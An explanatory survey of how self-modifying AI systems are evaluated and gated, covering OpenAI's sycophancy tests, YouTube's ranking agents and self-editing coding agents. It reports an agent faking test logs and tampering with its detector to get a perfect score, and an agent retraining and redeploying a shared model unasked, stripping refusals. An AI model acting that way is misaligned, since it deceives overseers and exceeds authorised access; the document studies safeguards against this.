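In its April account, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what matters than a rating given seconds after a reply, but it is still a form of approval, and users may be very satisfied after months of unjustified praise.

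The first published sycophancy scores appeared in August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety-test report published with the model. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, the share of sycophantic replies was lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

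These are large improvements, and the measurements from real conversations make them more convincing. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the scoring method misses subtle flattery, training can teach the model to flatter subtly, and a test that uses the same method will not detect it. Georgetown Law reports that experts had warned of this danger after the April update. To guard against it, OpenAI would need to judge releases with a method it did not use in training. For example, people could check whether a reply mentions a plan's flaws without knowing which model wrote it.

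### Testing in 2026

OpenAI's later system cards cover related harms more than sycophancy itself. The safety sections of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) contain no separate score for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but outsiders cannot use these cards to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

Both cards report tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the tests can reveal problems that build up gradually. They cover some of the most serious consequences of sycophancy, but a model could pass them and still be sycophantic about other subjects, such as users' business plans.

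OpenAI has also begun to forecast a new model's behaviour by replaying past conversations. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it had the new model rewrite the last reply in each ChatGPT conversation, then used an automatic grader to count the replies that broke its rules on disallowed content, such as harassment. The same method would work for flattery if OpenAI added a reliable grader, because flattery is common enough to measure in a modest sample. It would still miss some of flattery's effect, because the new model writes only the last reply and the user never reacts to it.

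In August 2026 OpenAI's checks again gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update to ChatGPT's models, reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's safety rules fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the updated models. The share that broke the rules therefore tripled. OpenAI had made these conversations deliberately difficult, and live tests showed no increase in undesirable replies. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the results differed.

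This decision had a better basis than the one in April 2025, because the live tests checked for bad replies rather than user satisfaction. How reassuring the results are depends on the size of the tests. Suppose the current model gives a harmful reply 2 times in 10,000 and the new one 3 times in 10,000. In a test with 50,000 replies from each model, the expected counts are 10 and 15, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 5 million replies from each, they are 1,000 and 1,500, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

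## YouTube's ranking model: AI agents that redesign a live system

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that redesign the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page, where a video plays next to suggestions for what to watch afterwards. The agents propose a change, write the code, train the new version and test it on live users. They therefore do design work that people did for the GPT-4o update and that engineers do in advance for a retraining pipeline such as TFX.

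The agents and the ranking model together form a self-modifying system in the strict sense, because the results of earlier versions shape later ones. Engineers still write the agents' instructions.

### What the agents may change

The agents work on three parts of the ranking model, and each part has its own specialist agent:

- The *optimiser* is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training. The agent can replace it or alter its settings, such as the size of each adjustment.
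- The *architecture* is the arrangement of the neural network's layers and connections. The agent can write new components as well as rearrange existing ones.
- The *reward* is the formula that turns users' behaviour into the score the model learns to maximise. The agent can add signals, remove them or combine them differently.

A typical change covers about ten lines of a model definition that is about a thousand lines long. The agents submit only a diff because the language model often left out settings or made syntax errors when engineers asked it for the whole file.

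Engineers, not the agents, choose the goal. They specify the "north star" metrics, the live measurements by which YouTube judges a change, and rank them by importance. They also set *guardrails*, limits on how far other metrics may move. Wang and colleagues publish no list of forbidden edits. Two Chinese companies with similar systems are more explicit about what agents may change. At NetEase, an automatic check before training sends back any proposal that alters the evaluation code (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, *AutoLR*, 2026). The video company Kuaishou lets its agents change only the live parameters on an approved list (*AgentX*, 2026).

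### The fast loop: from an idea to an offline score

The fast loop runs every day and wakes every five minutes to start new work or collect results. A candidate goes through it in four steps:

1. An agent reads the Experiment Journal, a shared record of earlier versions with their offline scores and any live results. It then forms a hypothesis, for example that the model has learned to favour clickbait and that the reward should penalise very short clicks.
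2. The agent writes the change as code, and a second agent reviews it and fixes syntax errors.
3. The system scores the candidate offline. For a new optimiser or architecture, it trains the model, which usually takes hours, and calculates the *loss*, a measure of the model's prediction errors. For a new reward, it searches the logs for correlations between the proposed signals and desirable behaviour, such as spending a long time on a video.
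4. The candidates with the best scores go to the slow loop.

The loop trains hundreds of candidates for the optimiser and architecture. The loss and the correlations are proxy metrics, which the system can calculate without showing any candidate to users.

### The slow loop: from an offline score to live users

Once a day, another agent ranks the candidates, chooses which ones to test on live traffic and decides which running tests to stop. Engineers can add their own candidates to the queue or reorder it. Each candidate then goes through validation, training and a live test, and the system writes the results into the journal for the fast loop to use.

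Wang and colleagues name these safeguards:

| Stage | Safeguard | Applied by |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Small edits to the live file; review for syntax errors | Agents |
| Offline scoring | Loss, or correlation with users' behaviour | Agents with scoring tools |
| Selection for a live test | Guardrails in the agent's instructions, such as a maximum rise of 1% in one metric | Slow-loop agent |
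| Validation | The code compiles, there is enough training data, and the model has not drifted from the baseline | Slow loop |
| Training | The system must save and release a numbered version before the test starts | Slow loop |
| Live test | A limited share of traffic; continuous monitoring, with the power to stop the test | Slow loop |
| Review | Examination of the final metrics | Engineers |

Everything before the live test is a pre-action check, and the limits during the test are procedural. Wang and colleagues describe no monitoring or rollback after a full launch, although the numbered versions would make a rollback easier.

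A guardrail in an agent's instructions is a weak check on its own, since a language model can misread or overlook it. Monitoring during the live test is a second chance to catch a violation. NetEase relies less on the language model and uses ordinary code to extract the metrics, apply the guardrails and decide whether to keep a candidate.

At YouTube, engineers need only supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics, so users can encounter a candidate before any person has examined it. *AutoLR* requires human review before a live test, as does *AgenticRecTune* (2026), a similar system for tuning recommendations. NetEase's engineers choose the candidates for live tests, and full release depends on a second review.

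YouTube's approach is reasonable for most changes to the optimiser, because a reviewer's judgement of them would be little better than the offline score. But for a new reward, human approval before the test would be worth the delay, because a person who reads the formula may notice that it favours something undesirable even if every metric looks good.

### What the agents achieved

Wang and colleagues report six improvements, each measured in an A/B test against the existing model. The first metric covers all of YouTube, and the second covers only the part of the site that uses the model. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 95% level.

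| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser (RMSprop in place of Adagrad) | +0.06%* | +0.12%* |
| Training four times as fast | −0.01% | +0.06% |
| Training a further two times as fast | +0.01% | +0.09%* |
| Gates that suppress unhelpful information | +0.06%* | +0.14%* |
| Refinement of those gates | −0.02% | +0.12%* |
| New reward | +0.03%* | +0.13%* |

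Gains this small can matter on a site with billions of users, and the two faster training methods also let the fast loop try more candidates. But only three of the six changes produced a significant gain across YouTube. The refined gates may have drawn viewing from other parts of the site, or they may have produced an overall gain too small for the test to detect. The test also could not rule out an overall loss, because a symmetrical 95% interval centred on −0.02% that includes zero must also include −0.04%, a loss larger than the new reward's gain.

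The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run one to ten. Wang and colleagues report zero engineering time per experiment, which cannot include the time people spend reviewing results.

### The comparison with engineers

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can surpass traditional engineering in model performance as well as speed. They base the performance claim on live tests in which the agents' changes did better than baselines that engineers had designed. These tests show that the agents could improve on the engineers' earlier work, but not that engineers would have achieved less with the same resources.

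The published results also cover only the agents' successes. They don't include how many candidates the agents tried for each improvement, or how many of those made things worse for the users who tested them. Failures can far outnumber successes. At Kuaishou, only 2.7% of the ideas from each AgentX worker (one running copy of the system) succeeded, against 5.1% of an engineer's. Each worker still produced 1.1 launchable results a week, against an engineer's 0.08, because it tried far more ideas.

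Some of the agents' gains may also have been easy to find. YouTube had traditionally left its optimiser unchanged because tuning it took too much engineering time, so the first system to search thoroughly had a good chance of finding something better. To compare agents with engineers fairly, YouTube could give both the same part of the model, the same goal and the same amount of live traffic, then count every candidate.

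### Why good offline scores can mislead

The ranking model learns from an engineered reward, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get better at earning a badly designed reward while satisfying users less. The logs are also limited because they record how people responded to the videos that earlier versions showed them, not to the ones a new version would choose.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often a candidate with a good offline score fails in live use. *AgentX* gives figures for a separate study of new model designs at Kuaishou. Of 180 completed runs, 104 beat the baseline offline. Kuaishou tested 22 of these live, but only five had positive results and two were fit to launch. The offline tests used public datasets and a simplified version of Kuaishou's model, so they were probably a poorer guide to live performance than YouTube's tests on its own data.

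An offline error can also carry over into later experiments. In NetEase's system, a candidate that passed a threshold in a single offline run became the baseline for the next one, and the setting that would have adjusted the threshold for random variation was off. Zhang and colleagues warn that a series of lucky results can then look like steady progress. YouTube's live tests make it harder for a candidate that was merely lucky offline to reach all users, but a lucky live result can still enter the journal and influence what the agents propose next.

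### What a live test can miss

YouTube runs each live test for "a specific duration" to capture delayed effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 13 organisations, which found that most tests across the industry last two weeks or less.

The experts considered short tests a good guide in most cases. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the size of an effect can change a great deal. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it approaches that size exponentially, the share visible after two weeks is

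1 − 0.5^(14/30) ≈ 0.28

An eventual loss of 0.05% would then show up as only 0.014%, which is smaller than the smallest YouTube-level effect that reached significance in the agents' tests (0.03%).

Occasionally the effect reverses over time, which the experts thought more likely when a change involves the quality of content. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active.

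A gate that relied on a three-week test of watch time would have rejected YouTube's improvement, and one that relied on a month of activity would have accepted Facebook's harmful change. A mistaken rejection could have lasting effects in the agents' system, because the journal would record the demotion of trashy videos as a failure and the fast loop is instructed to avoid directions that have failed live.

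The choice of metric can also hide a loss. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that clicks per active user can rise while total engagement falls. Suppose 1,000 users each click ten times a day. If a change drives 100 of them away and the rest click 10.5 times, the average rises 5% but total daily clicks fall from 10,000 to 9,450.

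Ranking changes seldom shift users' well-being, satisfaction or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. A live test that detects no effect on well-being is therefore weak evidence that a change is harmless.

The most reliable remedy is to keep a random group of users on the old version for several months. This is expensive, and those users miss any real improvements. When agents launch changes frequently, a company could not keep a separate group for each one. A single group that received none of the changes would show whether they had helped overall, but not which ones had done harm.

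### When an agent writes the reward

An agent that changes the optimiser or architecture can compare candidate models by their loss, because they all predict the same thing. A new reward changes what the model has to predict, so losses can't be compared in the same way. Clicks alone are easier to predict than a combination of clicks and satisfaction, so a model trained on clicks will have a lower loss without being better for users. A reward that gave every video the same score would be perfectly predictable but useless for ranking.

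The reward agent therefore looks for correlations in the logs. For example, it might find that videos people share have longer watch times. But people may share a video because they enjoyed watching it to the end, in which case recommending more of the videos people tend to share would not necessarily increase watch time.

Kuaishou's agents had a similar problem when they proposed rewarding videos that people shared, saved or replayed. In the first live test, watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to be reliable, while the number of active devices and some measures of variety fell slightly. The evaluation agent concluded that the signal also favoured bait-like videos. The agents used this result to design a second version, which ignored weak signals and adjusted the signals' weight to how active each user was. It raised watch time by 0.071%, and the measures of user experience remained stable.

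YouTube's agents developed a reward that combines three new signals: whether a user is actively engaging with the site, how much the user likes a channel, and the quality of the video. Wang and colleagues describe this as "redefining the business logic of success". The agents redefined success for training, but the live test still used metrics that people had chosen.

This separation gives only partial protection, because the reward agent searches for signals that correlate with engagement and the north star metrics include engagement measures such as watch time. A reward that encouraged compulsive viewing could score well on both the agent's signals and these metrics, just as GPT-4o's flattery got good ratings in both training and testing. YouTube would need at least one guardrail that does not depend on engagement, such as a survey asking users whether a video was worth their time.

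People also have to reconsider the live metrics from time to time. In 2012 YouTube's engineers changed its ranking to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. Clicks fell at first, so a gate that accepted only changes that increased clicks would have blocked this one. In the long term, however, more users kept coming back.

### Failed tests and harm to users

Wang and colleagues do not report how many candidates each check rejected, how many live tests the system stopped early, or whether YouTube ever had to reverse a launch. They also do not report the worst results among users in the tests. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate how many harmful changes the safeguards stop or how many good ones they reject.

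Kuaishou published more about its three-week trial, in which agents produced 374 ideas. Of these, 268 failed the review before coding. About 65% of those failed because another experiment was already using or had reserved the parameter, and 7.5% because they broke a fixed rule or went beyond what the agents were allowed to change. Of the 100 ideas that reached a live test, ten were fit to launch. The other 90 tests exposed users to changes that Kuaishou did not adopt, though many of these changes may have made no noticeable difference.

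Serious harm to a few people could go unnoticed if the figures for each test, however complete, were only averages. If one user in 1,000 doubled their viewing and nobody else changed, average watch time would rise by about 0.1%, close to the surface-level gains that YouTube's agents achieved. Engineers would have to examine how the extra viewing was spread across users to distinguish this from a small increase for everyone.

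## Coding agents that rewrite their own code or weights

Unlike YouTube's agents, which redesign a separate model, a coding agent can change itself. It edits programs and, apart from the language model it relies on, is itself a program. Researchers have built agents that rewrite their own code and, more recently, some that change their own weights.

### The Gödel machine: no change without a proof

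In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

Schmidhuber's shorter account, *2006* (2007), lists what the machine starts with. It has axioms, which are statements it takes as given, about its hardware, its own software and its surroundings. A utility function scores outcomes, for example by total future reward. A proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with proofs about them. In simplified form, a rewrite passes if the searcher can prove from the axioms that

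*U*(rewrite now) > *U*(keep searching)

where *U* is expected utility. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine has to prove that waiting would not pay. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

The machine may delete its proof searcher if it can prove that doing so is useful. Designers normally keep a gate out of the system's reach, but here the gate's own requirement for a proof protects it. This protection is only as good as the axioms and the utility function. If the function rewards speed and ignores privacy, the machine could correctly prove that a faster rewrite is useful even though it leaks private data.

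Some narrow changes can be checked by proof. For example, a programmer can prove that a faster sorting routine returns the same list as the old one for every input. But a coding agent can't prove that giving itself a new tool for running tests would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, depending on the language model's training and the task. A proof would need axioms that predict how billions of weights will respond to the tool on tasks that nobody has written yet. No such axioms exist, so designers have to accept weaker evidence, such as statistical tests or benchmark scores.

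### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an archive of tested versions

Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI among others, replaced proof with benchmark scores. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from one simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The weights of its language model stay fixed. Over 80 rounds the system produces 80 new agents, each in five steps:

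1. **Choice of a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive, its store of earlier versions.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent, the child.
4. **Benchmark test.** The child tries to solve a set of programming tasks.
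5. **Retention.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not need a higher score than its parent.

The choice of a parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* children that can edit code, its weight in the draw is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Suppose the archive holds three agents:

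| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The second-best agent is the likeliest parent because nobody has yet seen what its children can do. Even the weakest has a chance.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests to check the solutions. Each child first attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted another 50. A child that solved more than 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted 140 more. This staging saved money. Sixty tasks cost about $350, so running all 80 children on 60 tasks each would have cost about $28,000, more than the whole experiment cost.

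About half of the child agents (51.3%) could still edit code. The ability to edit code is a very loose requirement for keeping an agent, but as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out, keeping an agent for further search is a separate decision from deploying it. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have rejected both. An agent that is only stored in an archive can do little harm, so strict testing can wait until someone wants to deploy it.

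### Gains, comparisons and cost

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. Its changes included a more precise editing tool and a step that makes several attempts and chooses the best. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is to be expected, because the search selected the best agent using the smaller set.

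Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit hampered all the later ones. The evidence that agents became better at improving themselves is weaker. If both versions attempted 200 SWE-bench tasks, the 11-point gap between the first two rows is a little over twice its standard error of about 5 points, before allowing for variation between runs. The similar gap on Polyglot makes chance a less likely explanation. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot also gave consistent results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation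 of 2.3 points.

The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The comparison therefore does not show which method gives the most improvement per dollar.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned to program better or only to do well on their own benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, whose tasks it had never seen, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent with the same model. Other transfers helped less. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and when it was given either of two Claude models, its lead over the original on Polyglot shrank to little more than one point. Some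 improvements were general, but others seem to have compensated for weaknesses in a particular model.

### The safeguards, stage by stage

The DGM was a research system, and Zhang and colleagues did not use its agents for real software development. Their safeguards fall into the usual stages:

| Stage | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Before a child enters the archive | A sandbox with limited network access; edits restricted to the agent's own code; a test that the child can still edit code |
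| While an agent runs | Strict limits on time and computing resources; researchers monitor performance and code changes |
| Afterwards | A record of every change and its parent version, for review and rollback |

Agents also could not edit one part of the gate, the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. The paper is inconsistent about whether they could edit the rest. Its safety discussion limits self-modification to the agent's own Python code, while its ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses", the software that runs the tests.

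The system evaluated each change without human intervention. People could monitor a run, stop it or examine a suspicious edit, but no edit needed their approval. That is reasonable for agents confined to a sandbox, but it would be much riskier if a newly modified agent went straight to work on a company's software.

Proposing and testing were also not fully separate. The model that diagnosed failures could see the benchmark's private tests, which were hidden from the agents while they solved tasks, so it might have suggested changes tailored to those tests. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs and edits, and the successful transfers to other benchmarks support this finding. A stricter design would hide the final test's contents from every part of the system that proposes changes.

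### A perfect score without a repair

In a side experiment, the score became unreliable. The language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one case in which the model wrote a fake log showing that its tests had run and passed. The log then became part of the model's input, and the model later treated its code as tested.

Zhang and colleagues asked the DGM to fix this fault. They ran each new agent on three programming tasks and used an automatic detector to find false claims of tool use. An agent could earn up to two points per task, one for making no false claims and a second for also using tools throughout. Its final score was the average across the tasks.

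Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Choosing by score would have wrongly favored another agent, which reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two edits without solving the problem. It had interfered with the detection, despite an instruction to leave the relevant part of the code alone.

A high score is evidence of a repair only if repaired agents get it more often than unrepaired ones. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates really fix a fault, and a detector that no candidate can influence gives full marks to those 10 and, by mistake, to 5 others. A candidate with full marks then has a two-in-three chance of being a real repair. If another 35 candidates get full marks by interfering with the detector, the chance falls to one in five, because only 10 of the 50 are real repairs. If all 100 get full marks, the chance is one in ten, the same as before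 the test.

Interference with the scoring is a bigger problem in a search than in a one-off test, because a search keeps trying edits and builds on those that score well. If interfering takes two edits and a real repair takes twenty, the search is likely to find the interference first.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-editing because they had found that agents interfered with detection more often when the code was visible. Hiding the code reduced the interference but did not eliminate it, because the detector still depended on something the agents could change. A sounder design would have the sandbox record every tool call in a log that agents cannot write to or delete. The detector could then compare an agent's claims with that log.

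The researchers caught the false success because the DGM keeps a traceable record of every change. This check after the change caught what the score had missed, but it required a person to read the edit and understand its effect. That is feasible for 150 short edits, but with thousands, reviewers would have to choose which ones to read. A sudden perfect score would be a good reason to read the edit that produced it.

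### What later agents changed

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which appeared at about the same time as the DGM in 2025, showed that an agent could raise its score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks from 17% to 53% by editing itself. Most of the DGM's successors changed how the search works. Later that year, researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a parent agent by its descendants' results instead of its own score. If one agent solves 50% of tasks but its descendants average 42%, and another solves 45% but its descendants average 55%, the second is the better starting point. With the small model GPT-5-mini, the system solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*.

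In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed improvement, and the agents could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure too, but kept parent selection and evaluation fixed in the main experiments. They ran each method five times and reserved some tasks for a final test. The median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71%, although the original agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. When agents could not change the improvement procedure, the median stayed at 0. A version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not significantly different from 71%. The editable procedure may therefore save engineers work without producing better agents than a hand-adapted one.

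The evaluator can change as well. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes RQGM, a system that can revise its evaluator between periods of the search but not during one. Scores within a period are comparable, but a higher score in the next period may come from a better agent or an easier test. In another system in the same survey, the evaluator evolves along with the agent's skills and is checked against fixed reference judgments. Without those judgments, it can start passing everything while scores on the tasks still look satisfactory. A team that lets its evaluator change therefore needs a separate, fixed test to check it against.

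*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) relies on telling each agent not to modify tests or the evaluation system while it edits itself. The DGM agent with the perfect score ignored a similar instruction, so file permissions that make such edits impossible are a better safeguard.

### From code to weights

The DGM's agents could not change the weights of their language model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger et al. (2025) had a model direct its own weight updates and rewarded it according to how well the updated model performed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) had a model with 27 billion weights edit them directly, without any training. The best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen.

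The model could also decline to change. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five times, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The three edits gained 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5 points, though the last gain could easily be chance. An edit made under an earlier procedure, with no outside check before submission, gained only 1.1 points, but there are too few edits to show how much the check helped. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers recommend that a person approve every model that has changed itself.

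In those experiments, each session began with the original weights, so errors could not accumulate. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) removes this protection, because the edited model makes the next edit, but it adds others. The researchers use separate problems for screening candidates, for the gate and for the final test, and the model cannot see the gate's problems. The gate is also paired, meaning the old and new versions answer the same problems, so neither can benefit from an easier set. Another rule limits the size and complexity of each edit, but many small edits can still add up to a large one, as with the recalibrated trading model.

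*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can change its own weights between tasks, a period the paper calls the night. The agent studies a record of its practice attempts and can try out edits to its weights. The night ends with either an edit or no change, usually after a confirmation test on reserved tasks. The agent uses the resulting weights for all its later work, so a faulty edit can do harm in a way that a poor agent in the DGM's archive cannot.

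### An agent that retrained its own model unasked

In all these experiments, researchers set out to build a system that improves itself. Irregular, a laboratory that tests the security of AI systems, published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* on 16 September 2026. The paper describes an agent that changed its own model during ordinary maintenance work.

Irregular's researchers used an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and alter. The model was Alibaba's Qwen, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same stored file.

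The application translated plain English into "kelp", a database language that Irregular had invented. If a user asked for a new column in a table, for example, the application had to write the kelp command to add it. Because no model could have learned kelp from the internet, the application initially scored 0% on the test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the application handle the queries correctly, but did not mention training or replacing the model.

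The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and replaced the old version with the new one. This changed the model behind both the application and every future copy of the coding agent. The agent could instead have changed the software around the model, for example by adding a guide to kelp to the application's instructions.

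Irregular varied the conditions and found that agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less often when the application offered a clear fix of its own. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Their failure to complete updates gives some accidental protection, which will probably weaken as models get better at long tasks.

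The experiment does not measure how often agents do this in real companies. Irregular deliberately gave the agent everything it needed, including a way to put changes into live use, and chose a problem for which retraining was a natural solution. Many companies use models through an outside supplier, so their agents cannot reach the weights. But the experiment shows that an ordinary request can be enough to lead an agent to do this if a company hosts its own model and gives the agent similar access.

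### What the new model had gained and lost

Irregular also checked for side effects by putting invented private details in the data available for training. The updated model could reproduce some of them without access to the source, so a model might still reveal a customer's address after a company deletes the customer's file. In a second test, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional companies, then asked the agent to fix an application that refused too many questions. The agent retrained the model, which removed its refusals about those companies.

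Both effects spread to every service and agent that used the shared model. A test of whether the agent had done its assigned task would have missed them, because the translations had improved in the first case and the refusals had stopped, as requested, in the second.

A protected case would have caught the lost refusal. Before release, testers could ask the old and new models the forbidden questions and reject the new one if it answered. Memorized private data is harder to detect, because testers can search only for details they know about. It is safer to inspect the training data beforehand and remove anything private.

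### Separate permission to train and to deploy

Irregular is mainly concerned about agents that have permission both to train models and to deploy them. Each task can be legitimate engineering work, but an agent that does both can make lasting changes that were "never separately authorized". Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all, and on how the results are evaluated and approved.

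An agent could be allowed to copy the weights and train the copy in a sandbox, but not to write to the file that live systems load. A different account would deploy the new version once it had passed its tests and been approved. The server could enforce this by loading only models whose hash appears on a list that the agent cannot edit. The same check would have exposed the parameters changed without approval at Two Sigma.

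With these controls, Irregular's agent could still have discovered that fine-tuning helped. The new model would have stayed in the sandbox while testers checked whether it had stopped refusing requests the old model refused, and looked for other regressions. The old model would have remained in use. The company could also have stored separate copies of the model for the application and the coding agent, so that an approved change to one would not automatically change the other.

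A second account adds little protection if its owner approves everything, as Two Sigma's engineers did with their tickets. The approver doesn't always have to be a person. A company that retrains daily could give an automatic gate permission to deploy, as long as the agent can't control the gate. But if an agent starts retraining a model that nobody expected it to change, a person should first decide whether the change is within the agent's job.

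In *Weight Coding* (2026), a coding agent powered by Claude Opus 5.5 directly edits the weights of a recommendation model, so it changes another system rather than itself. The agent evaluated more than 2,000 combinations of edits in a sandbox with controlled access to the company's code and models. To filter out lucky results, it measured large effects again on data from other days and dropped any that switched between gain and loss. Engineers choose which remaining candidates to test on live users, then use the results to decide which to release. The agent carries out the deployment after an engineer approves it, so the company also needs a technical control that stops the agent from deploying without approval.

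## An external gate for an agent's own rules: the Self-Healing Harness

The Self-Healing Harness lets an AI agent write lasting rules for itself while it works, and uses separate software to decide which of them stay. Tayebati and colleagues, from the University of Illinois Chicago and the bank Capital One, published it in September 2026. The Harness reacts to failures during a continuing stream of tasks, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine searched for better agents in a research run. The Harness changes only the agent's instructions, not its model's weights. The agent writes all the rules, and no person approves them.

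### From a failure to a candidate rule

The Harness works in four steps: detect, notice, heal and validate.

To *detect* trouble, an evaluation service scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after each turn, for progress on the task and for coherence. It raises an alarm if the scores stall, meaning ten in a row without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best score so far is below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best. A low score alone doesn't raise an alarm, because an agent halfway through a long task hasn't finished it yet. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 raise no alarm, but a score of 0.6 followed by 0.4 does.

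After an alarm, the service checks whether the agent has just used the wrong tool or given a tool the wrong inputs. If it has, the Harness saves the session as a case to replay later. Otherwise the agent gets only a warning.

In the *notice* step, the Harness writes its finding to a workspace outside the conversation. The agent can't start its next turn until the scoring is finished, so it can still react within the same task. In the *heal* step, the agent opens the notice, studies the record of what went wrong and writes a candidate rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The rules are stored in files by topic. The agent normally sees only an index of these files and has to open a file to read its rules.

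In the *validate* step, the gate decides whether the candidate rule becomes permanent. The rule is already in force during this step, so a harmful one can affect live work before the gate rejects it. If an agent could delete customers' files or spend money, its operator would need to test each candidate rule in a sandbox first.

The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate or their records, but it has some influence over how the gate tests its rules. A rule can specify the metric it is meant to improve, and the gate uses that metric unless it has a direct measure of success.

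An evaluator can be out of the agent's reach and still be inaccurate. During development, the language models that judged the work wrongly penalised agents for using the Harness's own tools, such as the one for reading notices. In a sample of the judges' explanations, 14% cited these harmless actions as faults. New instructions to the judges reduced the share to 0.17%.

### The admission rule

To test a candidate by replay, the gate has the agent repeat saved sessions with the new rule in force and scores them again. Let *Δ*(*i*, *j*) be the new score minus the old one for case *i* on metric *j*, and let *t* be the target metric. The gate keeps the rule only if both conditions hold:

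*Δ*(*i*, *t*) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case *i*

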